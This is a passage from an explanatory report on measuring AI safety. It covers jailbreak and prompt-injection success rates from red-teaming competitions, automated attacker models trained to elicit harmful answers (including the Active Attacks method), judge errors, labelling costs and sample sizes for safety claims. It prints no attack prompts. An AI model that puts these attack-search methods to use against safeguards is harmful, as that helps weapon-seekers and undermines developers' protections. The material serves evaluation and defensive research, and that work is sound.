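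The tracker's main results for misuse and prompt injection need to be read separately because Gray Swan publishes the misuse figures on the tracker's site, while the news site iAfrica reports the prompt-injection figures.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological misuse | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
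| Indirect prompt injection | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

GPT-6.2 Sol's attack success rate for chemical misuse and Gemini 4 Argon's for prompt injection are both 2.3%, but Sol's is for one attempt and Argon's is for up to 15. With 15 independent attempts, Sol's rate could range from 2.3%, if 2.3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, to 1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 29%, if all requests are equally likely to succeed. iAfrica reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, so for many models the rate is probably higher with 15 attempts than with one.

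The two tests would measure different things even with the same number of attempts. The user is an attacker seeking help with a weapon in the misuse tests, but the victim in the prompt-injection test. A developer could improve one rate without affecting the other.

What counts as an attempt also seems to vary within the site. The misuse benchmarks include multi-turn attacks, so one attempt can apparently be a whole conversation, while in the November challenge each message counts as an attempt.

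### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually a language model trained to write prompts that elicit harmful answers. It writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a classifier scores the answer for harmfulness. Training uses the score as a reward, which makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. The cycle repeats for a set number of steps and produces a collection of successful prompts and a success rate.

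The weakness of this design is that rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to find a variety of failures. Suppose one kind of prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%. An attacker that writes only the first kind gets an average reward of 0.90, while one that writes both kinds equally often gets 0.75. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards the first kind. The second weakness may then go unreported, and a developer who fixed only what the attacker found would miss it.

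Researchers have tried rewarding the attacker for novelty, or training it to produce many kinds of successful prompt instead of only the best. GFlowNets take the second approach, training the attacker to write prompt x with probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where p₀(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt, r(x) is the prompt's average reward, and β controls how strongly the attacker favours high rewards. In theory, the attacker then produces every kind of failure some of the time. But it can learn only from failures it has already found, which are mostly the easy ones.

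Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, deal with this by changing the target during the search:

1. The attacker writes prompts as before, and the program stores those that succeed.
2. At regular intervals, the researchers train the target to refuse the stored prompts, which then earn little or no reward.
3. They return the attacker to its original state and clear its memory of earlier attempts, so that it doesn't keep trying what used to work.
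4. The attacker starts again on the altered target and has to find a different weakness.

In the example above, the target would learn to refuse the 90% prompts, and the 60% prompts would then earn the highest reward. The search moves from easy failures to harder ones, and the full collection keeps the prompts from every round.

Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a model to refuse prompts found by a GFlowNet alone, and another to refuse prompts found when Active Attacks was added to the GFlowNet. They then attacked each copy with the method it had not been trained against. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the first copy, while the GFlowNet alone succeeded 0.07% of the time against the second. Adding Active Attacks required only 6% more computation than using the GFlowNet alone.

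The difference of 31 percentage points is more informative than the researchers' figure of a more than 400-fold improvement, which is so large mainly because 0.07% is almost zero. This gap is good evidence that the older method had left many weaknesses unfixed, at least in the small open models that the researchers tested. However, the classifier that supplied the rewards also labelled which attacks had succeeded, so some of the successes may be classification errors.

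Active Attacks also finds failures rather than estimating a harm rate. The target changes after every round, so the overall success rate doesn't describe any single version of the target. The method requires training the target, which outside testers of closed models usually can't do. Other search methods don't change the target. Bayesian red teaming, for instance, chooses the next prompt to try using a predictive model that takes little compute.

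*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attackers trained by existing methods can fail completely against frontier models, the most capable ones available. Attackers that never succeed receive no reward, so they have nothing to learn from. A success rate of zero may therefore mean only that the attacker never learned to attack.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the comparisons people draw from published attack success rates are often unsupported. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

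They set two conditions for a fair comparison. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. To show this, a tester must specify what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the attacks represent, and the attack conditions, including how the tester combines repeated attempts. Second, the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities accurately.

Published work often fails the first condition because of repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they leave it unclear how much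 the jailbreak helped beyond repeating the request.

The second condition can fail even when both models face the same judge. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to 50% of prompts, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. If the judge's errors are mostly missed harmful responses for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%. The prompts can also be flawed. The researchers examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the earlier study and found only one that would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy.

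Comparisons between Gray Swan's competitions fail the first condition. The success rate was 3.2% in late 2025 and 2.8% in November 2026, but this drop isn't evidence of progress, because the earlier figure counts deduplicated interactions, the later one counts messages, and the models were different. In another challenge, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if it worked in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. This higher rate doesn't show that the models in that challenge were weaker.

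Success rates for people and automated attackers may not be comparable even when both attack the same model in the same scenarios. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 28.6% of the time on its first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Arena scenarios, compared with 1.0% per attempt for people. The human figure includes the attempts participants made while learning what worked, whereas the program had already learned its strategies. The program may well be the better attacker, but these two rates don't measure how much better it is.

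The choice of conditions can also change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that single-turn and multi-turn attacks produced different rankings of 15 closed models. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% to 73% when attackers could continue the conversation. The failure rate of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high single-turn rate to about 8%, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15. An attacker with several turns can always use a single-turn attack, so this fall suggests that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns.

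Comparisons between models are much more reliable within a single competition. All participants have the same rules and judges, and in the Arena they don't know which model is which. Differences in effort could explain a small gap between two models, but could hardly explain the 38-fold gap between GPT-6.1 Terra and Nemotron in November.

The best reply to the critique is to give every model the same attacks, judge and number of attempts, which removes most of the remaining differences. Dziemian and colleagues did this when they re-ran the successful attacks from the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust model, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest by a wide margin, but its rate of 45% was now lower than those of Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Opus's lead is more convincing because it held in both comparisons. Gemini's last place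 in the competition was evidently due partly to how people had attacked it.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI used a similar design for a public ranking of four models, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, and counted those that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area of risk. It found 448 such attacks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ranked in the same order under both kinds of attack, so the ranking doesn't depend on how many of each FAR.AI ran.

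This reply works for comparing models on the same test, which is most of what readers want from the tracker. The rates still depend on the chosen attacks, so they aren't meaningful outside the test. Testers also need to check the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

Fixed attacks also go out of date. Gray Swan's Andy Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests whose attacks don't adapt to the target give a false sense of security. That applies to stored Arena attacks, particularly since Gray Swan shares attack data with developers, who can use it to make their models more robust. The alternative is to hold an adaptive attacker's procedure and budget constant instead of its attacks.

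Neither arrangement shows how much data a comparison needs. Kaur points out that Chouldechova and colleagues identify the gap between the evidence and the claim but don't calculate how large it is or when more tests would close it.

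## The cost of responses and ratings, and the correction of judge errors

More data makes a comparison more precise, but every response and verdict costs money. The budget of a safety evaluation can be written as

B = A + n(c_r + c_j) + m·c_h.

Here A is the cost of generating the attacks, n is the number of responses, c_r is the price of each response, and c_j is the price of a judge's verdict on it. People label m of the responses at a price of c_h each. In tests that use single prompts, human labels are usually the largest expense by far, so testers leave most of the rating to a judge. They must then correct for the judge's mistakes, which requires some human labels.

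### Prices in late 2026

Reusing a fixed prompt set costs almost nothing, so A is close to zero. Attacks by people cost more, and competition prizes give a rough idea of how much. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes since September 2024 for 8.5 million conversations, or at least about 12 cents per conversation. In its first competition, in 2024, it paid $40,000 for 100,000 attempts, or 40 cents each. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a conversation can contain many attempts.

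Prize money also understates the full cost because it leaves out the platform, the staff, the model responses and the time of the many participants who win nothing. Attacks may be getting more expensive. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company offered $300,000 for a single prompt-injection challenge that ran until 2 November, its largest yet. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The tracker lists no prize total for the later November challenge, which had 5.7 million attempts.

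Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, with a discount for input that it has recently processed and stored. The table below applies these rates to a hypothetical test with a 500-token prompt and an 800-token response. The judge reads 2,000 tokens, including its instructions, and returns one token. The Luna rates are from OpenAI, and the other two are from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, a German article on the November release.

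| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 responses | 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $36 | $16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $9 | $4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.20 |

A judge costs more if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If Astra wrote 500 tokens of reasoning each time, 1,000 verdicts would cost $36 instead of $16. But evaluations can usually wait, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows discounts of 30% for requests that can wait two hours and 40% for those that can wait eight.

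Prices for small models have fallen quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GPT-6 Luna costs half as much, so the input for a verdict from OpenAI's cheapest model now costs about a tenth of what it did before the July cut. Switching to a cheaper judge can change the measured harm rate, so a tester who switches should also run the new judge on the old responses. This is cheap because the target model doesn't have to answer again.

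The cost of a conversation grows faster than its number of turns, because the model processes all the earlier messages again at each turn. If each user message has 100 tokens and each reply has 400, one exchange with GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 0.4 cents, while a twenty-turn conversation costs about 27 cents, or 65 times as much. The discount for stored input removes most of this extra cost. An automated attacker or simulated user adds the cost of its own tokens.

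Capability evaluations on long tasks usually use far more tokens than adversarial safety tests. Some frontier capability evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute presents a tool that ends a run once the estimate is precise enough. At Astra's rates, 100 million tokens cost $4,000 if they are all output, $800 if all new input, and $40 if all stored input. An agent rereads its own history at every step, so much of the total may be charged at the lowest rate.

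The price of human labels varies with the rater's expertise and the time each response takes. For illustration, the examples below assume $1 for a label from a crowd worker (two minutes at $30 an hour) and $25 for one from an expert (fifteen minutes at $100 an hour). Generating 1,000 responses with Sol costs $9, and judging them with Luna costs 20 cents. Labeling them all would cost $1,000 with crowd workers or $25,000 with experts. Even at a tenth of the assumed pay, the labels would cost more than the responses and verdicts combined. For an agent that uses millions of tokens on each task, the responses can cost more than the labels, in which case a cheap judge saves little.

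### How reliable the judges are

The cheapest judges are simple rules, such as a search for particular phrases. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules work in Garak, a widely used open-source program that attacks a model with ready-made prompts and reports an attack success rate for each category. Rules make up 82% of Garak's built-in judges.

The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times. They set the temperature to zero so that responses would vary little between runs. Two judges then assessed the same stored responses. One was Garak's default judge for the category, and the other was the language model Grok 4.1 with general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

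The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. They disagreed on 97% of responses in the Misleading category and 1.3% in Continuation, so the rules for Continuation are probably good enough.

Two judges can disagree on individual responses and still report the same success rate. If one judge flags 20 responses out of 100 and the other flags 20 different ones, they disagree on 40 responses but both report a rate of 20%. The disagreement rate is therefore an upper limit on the difference between the two success rates. The main finding of Erez and colleagues, that reported rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, is also an upper limit. They base these ranges on how often Grok disagreed with a third judge, which in effect assumes that all of the disagreements change the rate in the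 same direction.

The third judge, GPT-5.2, was instructed to make several checks before reaching a verdict. It was the reference for the 22 categories with high disagreement. Garak's default judges matched it on 72% of responses and Grok matched it on 89%, so the improvement came from replacing rules with a language model. Garak's judge for the malware category matched the reference on only 21% of responses, compared with 95% for Grok. But the default judges matched the reference more often than Grok did in four categories, including one that tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data.

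Replacing only the worst rule-based judges with Grok is worthwhile. Generating the responses for a scan cost about $15, and having Grok judge every category added $5.25. Replacing the few judges where Grok helped most raised agreement to 81.9% for $0.15, and replacing a further group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66 in total. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 judges replaced, then fell slightly. A single category with very long prompts accounted for almost half of the input tokens.

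In one place the paper lists up to 1,800 responses per scan, but its overall total implies about 2,500. Each response therefore costs between 0.6 and 0.8 cents and each verdict between 0.2 and 0.3 cents, which is close to the costs in the invented test above with Sol as both target and judge.

A majority vote of Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 matched the reference on 88.1% of responses, slightly less than Grok alone. Voting works best when the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes, but here the two weaker judges could outvote the stronger one.

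All of these figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. To check its labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with him on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7% of responses and Grok disagrees with it on 11%, Grok's agreement with a person could be from about 82% to 96%, depending on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

A judge's errors also bias the estimated success rate when they fall more often in one direction. GPT-5.2 wrongly marked ten of the 200 attacks as successful and missed four successful ones, so it overstated the success rate by three percentage points. That hardly matters when the true rate is 40%, but it would turn a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 4%.

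### Raters as an imperfect reference

Human labels are the usual reference for checking a judge, but people make mistakes and disagree about what counts as harm. In the Garak study a single person supplied the labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. Some categories were clearly hard to judge. In Topic, which tests whether a model will discuss controversial subjects, no judge matched GPT-5.2 on more than 63% of responses. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every judge does badly, the definition of a successful attack may be ambiguous, and that testers may need to rewrite the attack or drop it.

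When harm is rare, even a small error rate among raters can distort the measured harm rate. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and raters catch 95% of the harmful responses but also wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones. They will report a harm rate of 0.95% + 0.99% = 1.94%, almost twice the true figure. Asking two more raters to check each harmful verdict would add only about 4% to the number of ratings and, if raters err independently, would remove most of the false alarms. It wouldn't recover the harmful responses the first rater missed.

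Extra ratings don't settle real differences of opinion. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, lets researchers study these differences. In one part of it, more than 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 conversations with a chatbot, and the dataset includes their individual ratings instead of reducing them to a single verdict.

The measured harm rate can depend on how the tester handles split votes. Suppose 40% of raters consider ten out of 100 responses harmful, and all raters consider the other 90 harmless. Under majority rule, the harm rate is 0%. If the tester averages the votes, it is 4%. If one objection among many raters is enough, it is about 10%. Each is a reasonable definition of harm for some purpose, so the tester has to choose one before collecting labels and report the choice.

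The choice between the average vote and majority rule also affects how many ratings are needed. To estimate the average vote, a tester needs only one randomly chosen rater per response, because differences between raters average out over many responses, just as the randomness in a model's answers does. Majority rule requires several raters per response, at least for responses that divide opinion. Under either rule, the result depends on who the raters are. The corrections below only bring the judge's result into line with what the raters would have decided, so they cannot make an estimate more accurate than the raters' own decisions.

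### Correcting the flagged share

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful responses that a judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag. Suppose a target model has a harm rate of 1% and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless responses, or 198. In total, it flags 288 responses, or 2.88%, which is nearly three times the true harm rate, and fewer than a third of the flags are correct.

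This judge gives the right verdict on 97.9% of responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99% while missing every harmful one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge's quality when harm is rare, and testers need to publish sensitivity and specificity separately.

If a tester knows both, the correction is simple. The flagged share q consists of correct flags and false alarms:

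q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for the harm rate p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, p = (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88 = 1%.

The correction is only as good as the values that go into it, and at low harm rates nearly everything depends on specificity. If the tester believed that the sensitivity was 80% instead of 90%, the result would be 1.13%, still close to the truth. But small errors in specificity have much larger effects:

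| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.56% |
| 98.0% (correct) | 1.00% |
| 97.5% | 0.43% |
| 97.0% | −0.14% |

A tester who gets a negative harm rate can tell that something is wrong, because a negative rate is impossible, but the 0.43% looks plausible and would give the tester no reason to suspect an error.

Measuring the specificity accurately enough takes many labels. With 1,000 labelled harmless responses, its standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, and this alone gives the corrected harm rate a standard error of about 0.50 points. If the tester instead labelled 1,000 random responses and ignored the judge, the harm rate's standard error would be 0.31 points. The correction therefore makes sense mainly when a tester can measure the judge once and use the result in many evaluations.

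Reusing an estimate of a judge's specificity can introduce errors, because specificity depends on the responses. A judge may seldom flag harmless answers about cooking but often flag harmless answers about household chemicals. GPT-5.2 raised ten false alarms in the hand-labelled Garak sample, so its specificity was at most about 95% on those responses, which came from attacks and were often hard to classify. Its specificity would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, in which case a tester who used the 95% figure there would subtract too many false alarms.

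Comparing two models is easier. If a second model has a harm rate of 0.5%, the same judge flags 2.44% of its responses. Its harm rate then appears only 15% lower than the first model's, when it is actually half. The flagged shares differ by 0.44 points, and dividing this by Se + Sp − 1 = 0.88 gives the true difference of 0.5 points. The specificity matters very little here because the false alarms largely cancel. This holds only if the judge errs in the same way on both models.

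### Prediction-powered inference

A tester can also correct the estimate without knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels:

1. The judge gives a verdict on every response, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the tester takes the average.
2. Raters label a random sample of the same responses.
3. For each labelled response, the tester subtracts the judge's verdict from the rater's.
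4. The tester adds the average of these differences to the judge's average.

In the example, the judge flags 2.88% of a very large set of responses. Raters label 1,000 of these and find about ten harmful, while the judge flags about 29 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate is therefore about 1.9 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 2.88% gives a corrected estimate of about 1%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's bias is measured on a sample of the responses being tested.

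Being right on average doesn't make it precise. If H is the rater's verdict and G the judge's, the variance of the estimate is roughly

Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n

for N judged and n labelled responses. With a very large judged set, only the second part matters. Using labels alone gives a variance of Var(H)/n. In the example Var(H) is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, but Var(H − G) is 0.0204. Prediction-powered inference in this plain form would therefore need about twice as many labels as ignoring the judge altogether.

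Subtracting the judge's verdicts adds more noise than it removes because the judge raises too many false alarms. Among 1,000 labelled responses, only about ten are harmful, but the judge and the rater disagree on about 21, nearly all of which are false alarms. The number of disagreements therefore varies more from sample to sample than the number of harmful responses does.

The tester can fix this by giving the judge less weight, multiplying each of its verdicts by a number λ in both the average and the differences. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(H, G)/Var(G), where the covariance Cov(H, G) measures how far the two verdicts rise and fall together. In the example λ is about 0.31, so a flag counts as 0.31 of a harmful response, which is almost exactly the share of flags that are correct. The variance falls to 0.0072, 27% below its value with labels alone, so a tester who also uses the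 judge could get the precision of 1,000 labels from about 730.

That is a fairly small saving for a judge that is right 97.9% of the time. The table shows how the saving changes with judge quality and the harm rate, assuming the best weight and a very large judged set.

| Harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 27% |
| 1% | 100% | 98% | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.5% | 58% |
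| 10% | 90% | 98% | 72% |

At a harm rate of 1%, cutting the judge's false alarms by three quarters would more than double the saving, whereas catching every harmful response would hardly help. The same judge is much more useful at a harm rate of 10%, because most of its flags are then correct. Tests where failures are common therefore overstate how well the method would work on a model that rarely fails.

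### Dividing the budget between judge and raters

So far the number of labels has been fixed in advance, but a tester with a fixed budget has to decide whether to buy more labels or more judged responses. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how best to divide a budget between a cheap, less accurate "weak rater" and an expensive, more accurate "strong rater". In a safety test, the weak rater would usually be a judge and the strong rater a person, but the strong rater can also be a larger model.

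In this method, every response gets a verdict G from the weak rater and, with probability π, a verdict H from the strong rater. A response with only the weak verdict contributes G to the average, and a response with both contributes G + (H − G)/π. Dividing the correction, H − G, by π makes up for the responses that the strong rater never saw. If π is 0.1, for example, each correction counts ten times.

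A low π leaves more money for new responses but makes each correction count for more, which adds noise. Let k be the price of a weak verdict divided by the price of a strong one, and let E be the average of (H − G)². The best fixed probability is

π = √(k × E/(Var(H) − E)), if E is less than Var(H)/(1 + k).

Otherwise the best choice is π = 1, meaning the strong rater labels everything and the weak rater is a waste of money. The formula gives fewer strong verdicts when weak ones are cheaper and more accurate.

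The judge in the running example fails the condition because its E of 0.0208 is more than twice the Var(H) of 0.0099, so the policy would be to have people label everything. The tester can fix this by calibrating the judge, which means replacing its verdicts with realistic probabilities, 0.31 for a flag and 0.001 for no flag. Calibration serves the same purpose as the weight λ and lowers E to 0.0072.

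Angelopoulos and colleagues count only the price of the weak rating, but a safety tester also has to pay for each new response. With Sol as the target and Luna as the judge, a response and its rating together cost about one cent. If a crowd label costs $1, then k = 0.01 and the best π is about 16%. A budget of $1,000 would pay for about 5,800 judged responses and 940 labels, with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. If every response were labelled, the same budget would cover 990 responses, with a standard error of 0.32 points. The mixed design can reach the same precision for about 19% less money. With experts at $25 per label, the best π falls to about 3% and the saving rises to 26%. With this judge, the saving can't exceed 27%, however cheap the ratings become.

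The researchers also derive an active policy, in which π varies between responses. The best π is proportional to √u(x), up to a maximum of 1, where u(x) is the weak rater's expected squared error on response x. Above a threshold of uncertainty, the strong rater always labels the response. The threshold has no exact formula, so the tester finds it by trying a range of values. In a safety test, this would mostly mean sending people the responses that the judge has flagged.

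The active policy helps only if the judge is much more reliable on some responses than on others and the tester can tell which. In simulations, its advantage over a fixed π disappeared when the judge was equally uncertain about every response. Yes-or-no verdicts leave less room for improvement than scores on an open scale, because a judge that is nearly always right leaves few errors to target.

On real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The strong rater was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The weak rater was Gemma 3 4B, a small model the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of models. To get a typical error of five percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget that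 the strong rater needed alone. When the researchers kept only the comparisons where Gemma was most and least certain, the policy needed about half.

A second experiment used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document. Both policies again did better than labels alone, but the active policy was only slightly better than the fixed one. A version of the active policy with perfect knowledge of the judge's errors often did much better, so the active policy could improve if judges estimated their own uncertainty more accurately.

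None of these was a safety test, and the savings may not carry over to safety evaluation. An error of five percentage points is acceptable for a win rate but too large for measuring a harm rate of 1%. The 60% saving also came from a weak rater trained to imitate the strong one, which was a language model. Human raters may be harder to imitate, especially on questions they disagree about.

Rare harm also makes the policy harder to set up, because the tester has to estimate E and Var(H) before calculating the best π. In some of the experiments, the strong rater labelled the first 200 examples for this purpose. At a harm rate of 1%, 200 responses contain two harmful ones on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. If they contained none, the estimate of Var(H) would be zero, and under the formula the strong rater would have to label every response.

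Testers can instead reuse values from an earlier evaluation. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues took the values from other pairs of models and found that this worked better than starting from 200 labels. Developers who test each new model on the same benchmark could do the same. This is less risky than borrowing a specificity, because if the values are wrong, the tester will label too many or too few responses and get a less precise estimate, but one that is still right on average.

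## How many tests a safety claim needs and when testing can stop

When harm is rare, a small set of tests can easily miss it, so finding no harm is weak evidence of safety. The number of tests a developer needs depends mostly on the claim. Showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit usually takes fewer tests than showing that a new model is safer than an old one. The number needed also depends on whether the tests are independent and whether the developer sets the number in advance or stops once the results look good enough.

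### What a clean result rules out

If the harm rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests produce no harmful response is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, also without harmful responses, this bound falls to 0.14%, or one in 701. A single harmful response among the 520 would raise the bound to about 0.9%.

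If the judge misses one harmful response in ten, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64%. A judge with a specificity of 98% will also flag about ten of 520 harmless responses, so the result can be called clean only after people have checked the flags. The bound applies only to prompts from the distribution that the tester sampled, and Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench differ measurably from ordinary user requests.

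Kaur calculates the probability of false certification, in which a model with an unacceptable harm rate p gives no harmful responses in n tests, as (1 − p)^n. At a harm rate of 0.1%, this probability is 59% with AdvBench and 73% with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 tests at a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

However, requiring zero harmful responses can reject acceptable models. Suppose a harmful-response rate of 1% is too high but 0.5% is acceptable. A model with a 0.5% rate would pass 299 tests with no harmful responses only 22% of the time. A tester could instead run 2,000 tests and allow up to 12 harmful responses. A model with a 1% rate would then pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate about 79% of the time. This rejects the acceptable model less often but takes almost seven times as many tests.

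### How strongly a clean result favours safety

Kaur's preprint, which has a single author, also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses: that the model has an elevated harm rate p_u, or that it has an acceptable rate r·p_u, where r is less than 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

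Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − r·p_u)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. If 520 tests find no harm, Λ is 0.77 for an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same result would lower it to about 7%. A clean result is more informative when harm is common because finding no harm is then more surprising.

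To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, a tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − r·p_u)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5.

| Standard for a clean result | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of elevated risk cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
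| Odds cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, a clean result has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a hundredth before release makes sense. At a rate of 1%, that takes 915 tests, which is well within current practice.

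Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that any one result can shift the odds of elevated risk within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 tests, a clean result can't halve those odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and rely on other evidence.

The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and it looks too low for short text responses. At the prices in the previous section, 300,000 responses from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $2,700 and Luna's verdicts another $60. If Luna flagged 2% of the responses, checking the flags at $1 each would add $6,000. Finding 300,000 independent prompts is harder. A developer can draw them from user traffic, but a tester who writes requests for help with weapons will run out of new ideas much sooner. Methods such as importance sampling can reduce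 the number of tests needed for rare harms, at least for testers with enough access to the model.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful response. With 520 tests and r = 0.5, the clean result is the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above 0.13%. At an elevated rate of 1%, though, one harmful response in 520 is also evidence of safety. We would expect about five harmful responses at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so seeing only one favours the acceptable rate.

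### Detecting a difference between two models

Safety reports often claim that a new model produces less harm than its predecessor. Whether a test can support this depends on its power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For separate random samples of prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% then takes 3,679 prompts per model, as Kaur calculates, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect a rise. With 520 prompts, the tester would expect about five harmful responses from the old model and between two and three from the new one, a gap that chance alone often produces.

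Kaur applied this standard to eight widely used test suites. None reached 80% power for a halving from 1%:

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Half of the suites had enough power when the starting rate was 8%. Seven of the eight had the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. A suite can therefore be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate but far too small to compare two models.

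Kaur ran no models for this audit. The power figures depend only on the number of prompts and on harm rates that Kaur assumed from sparse published estimates, and Kaur treated all prompts as independent. Some of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is best read as a table of what given sample sizes can detect.

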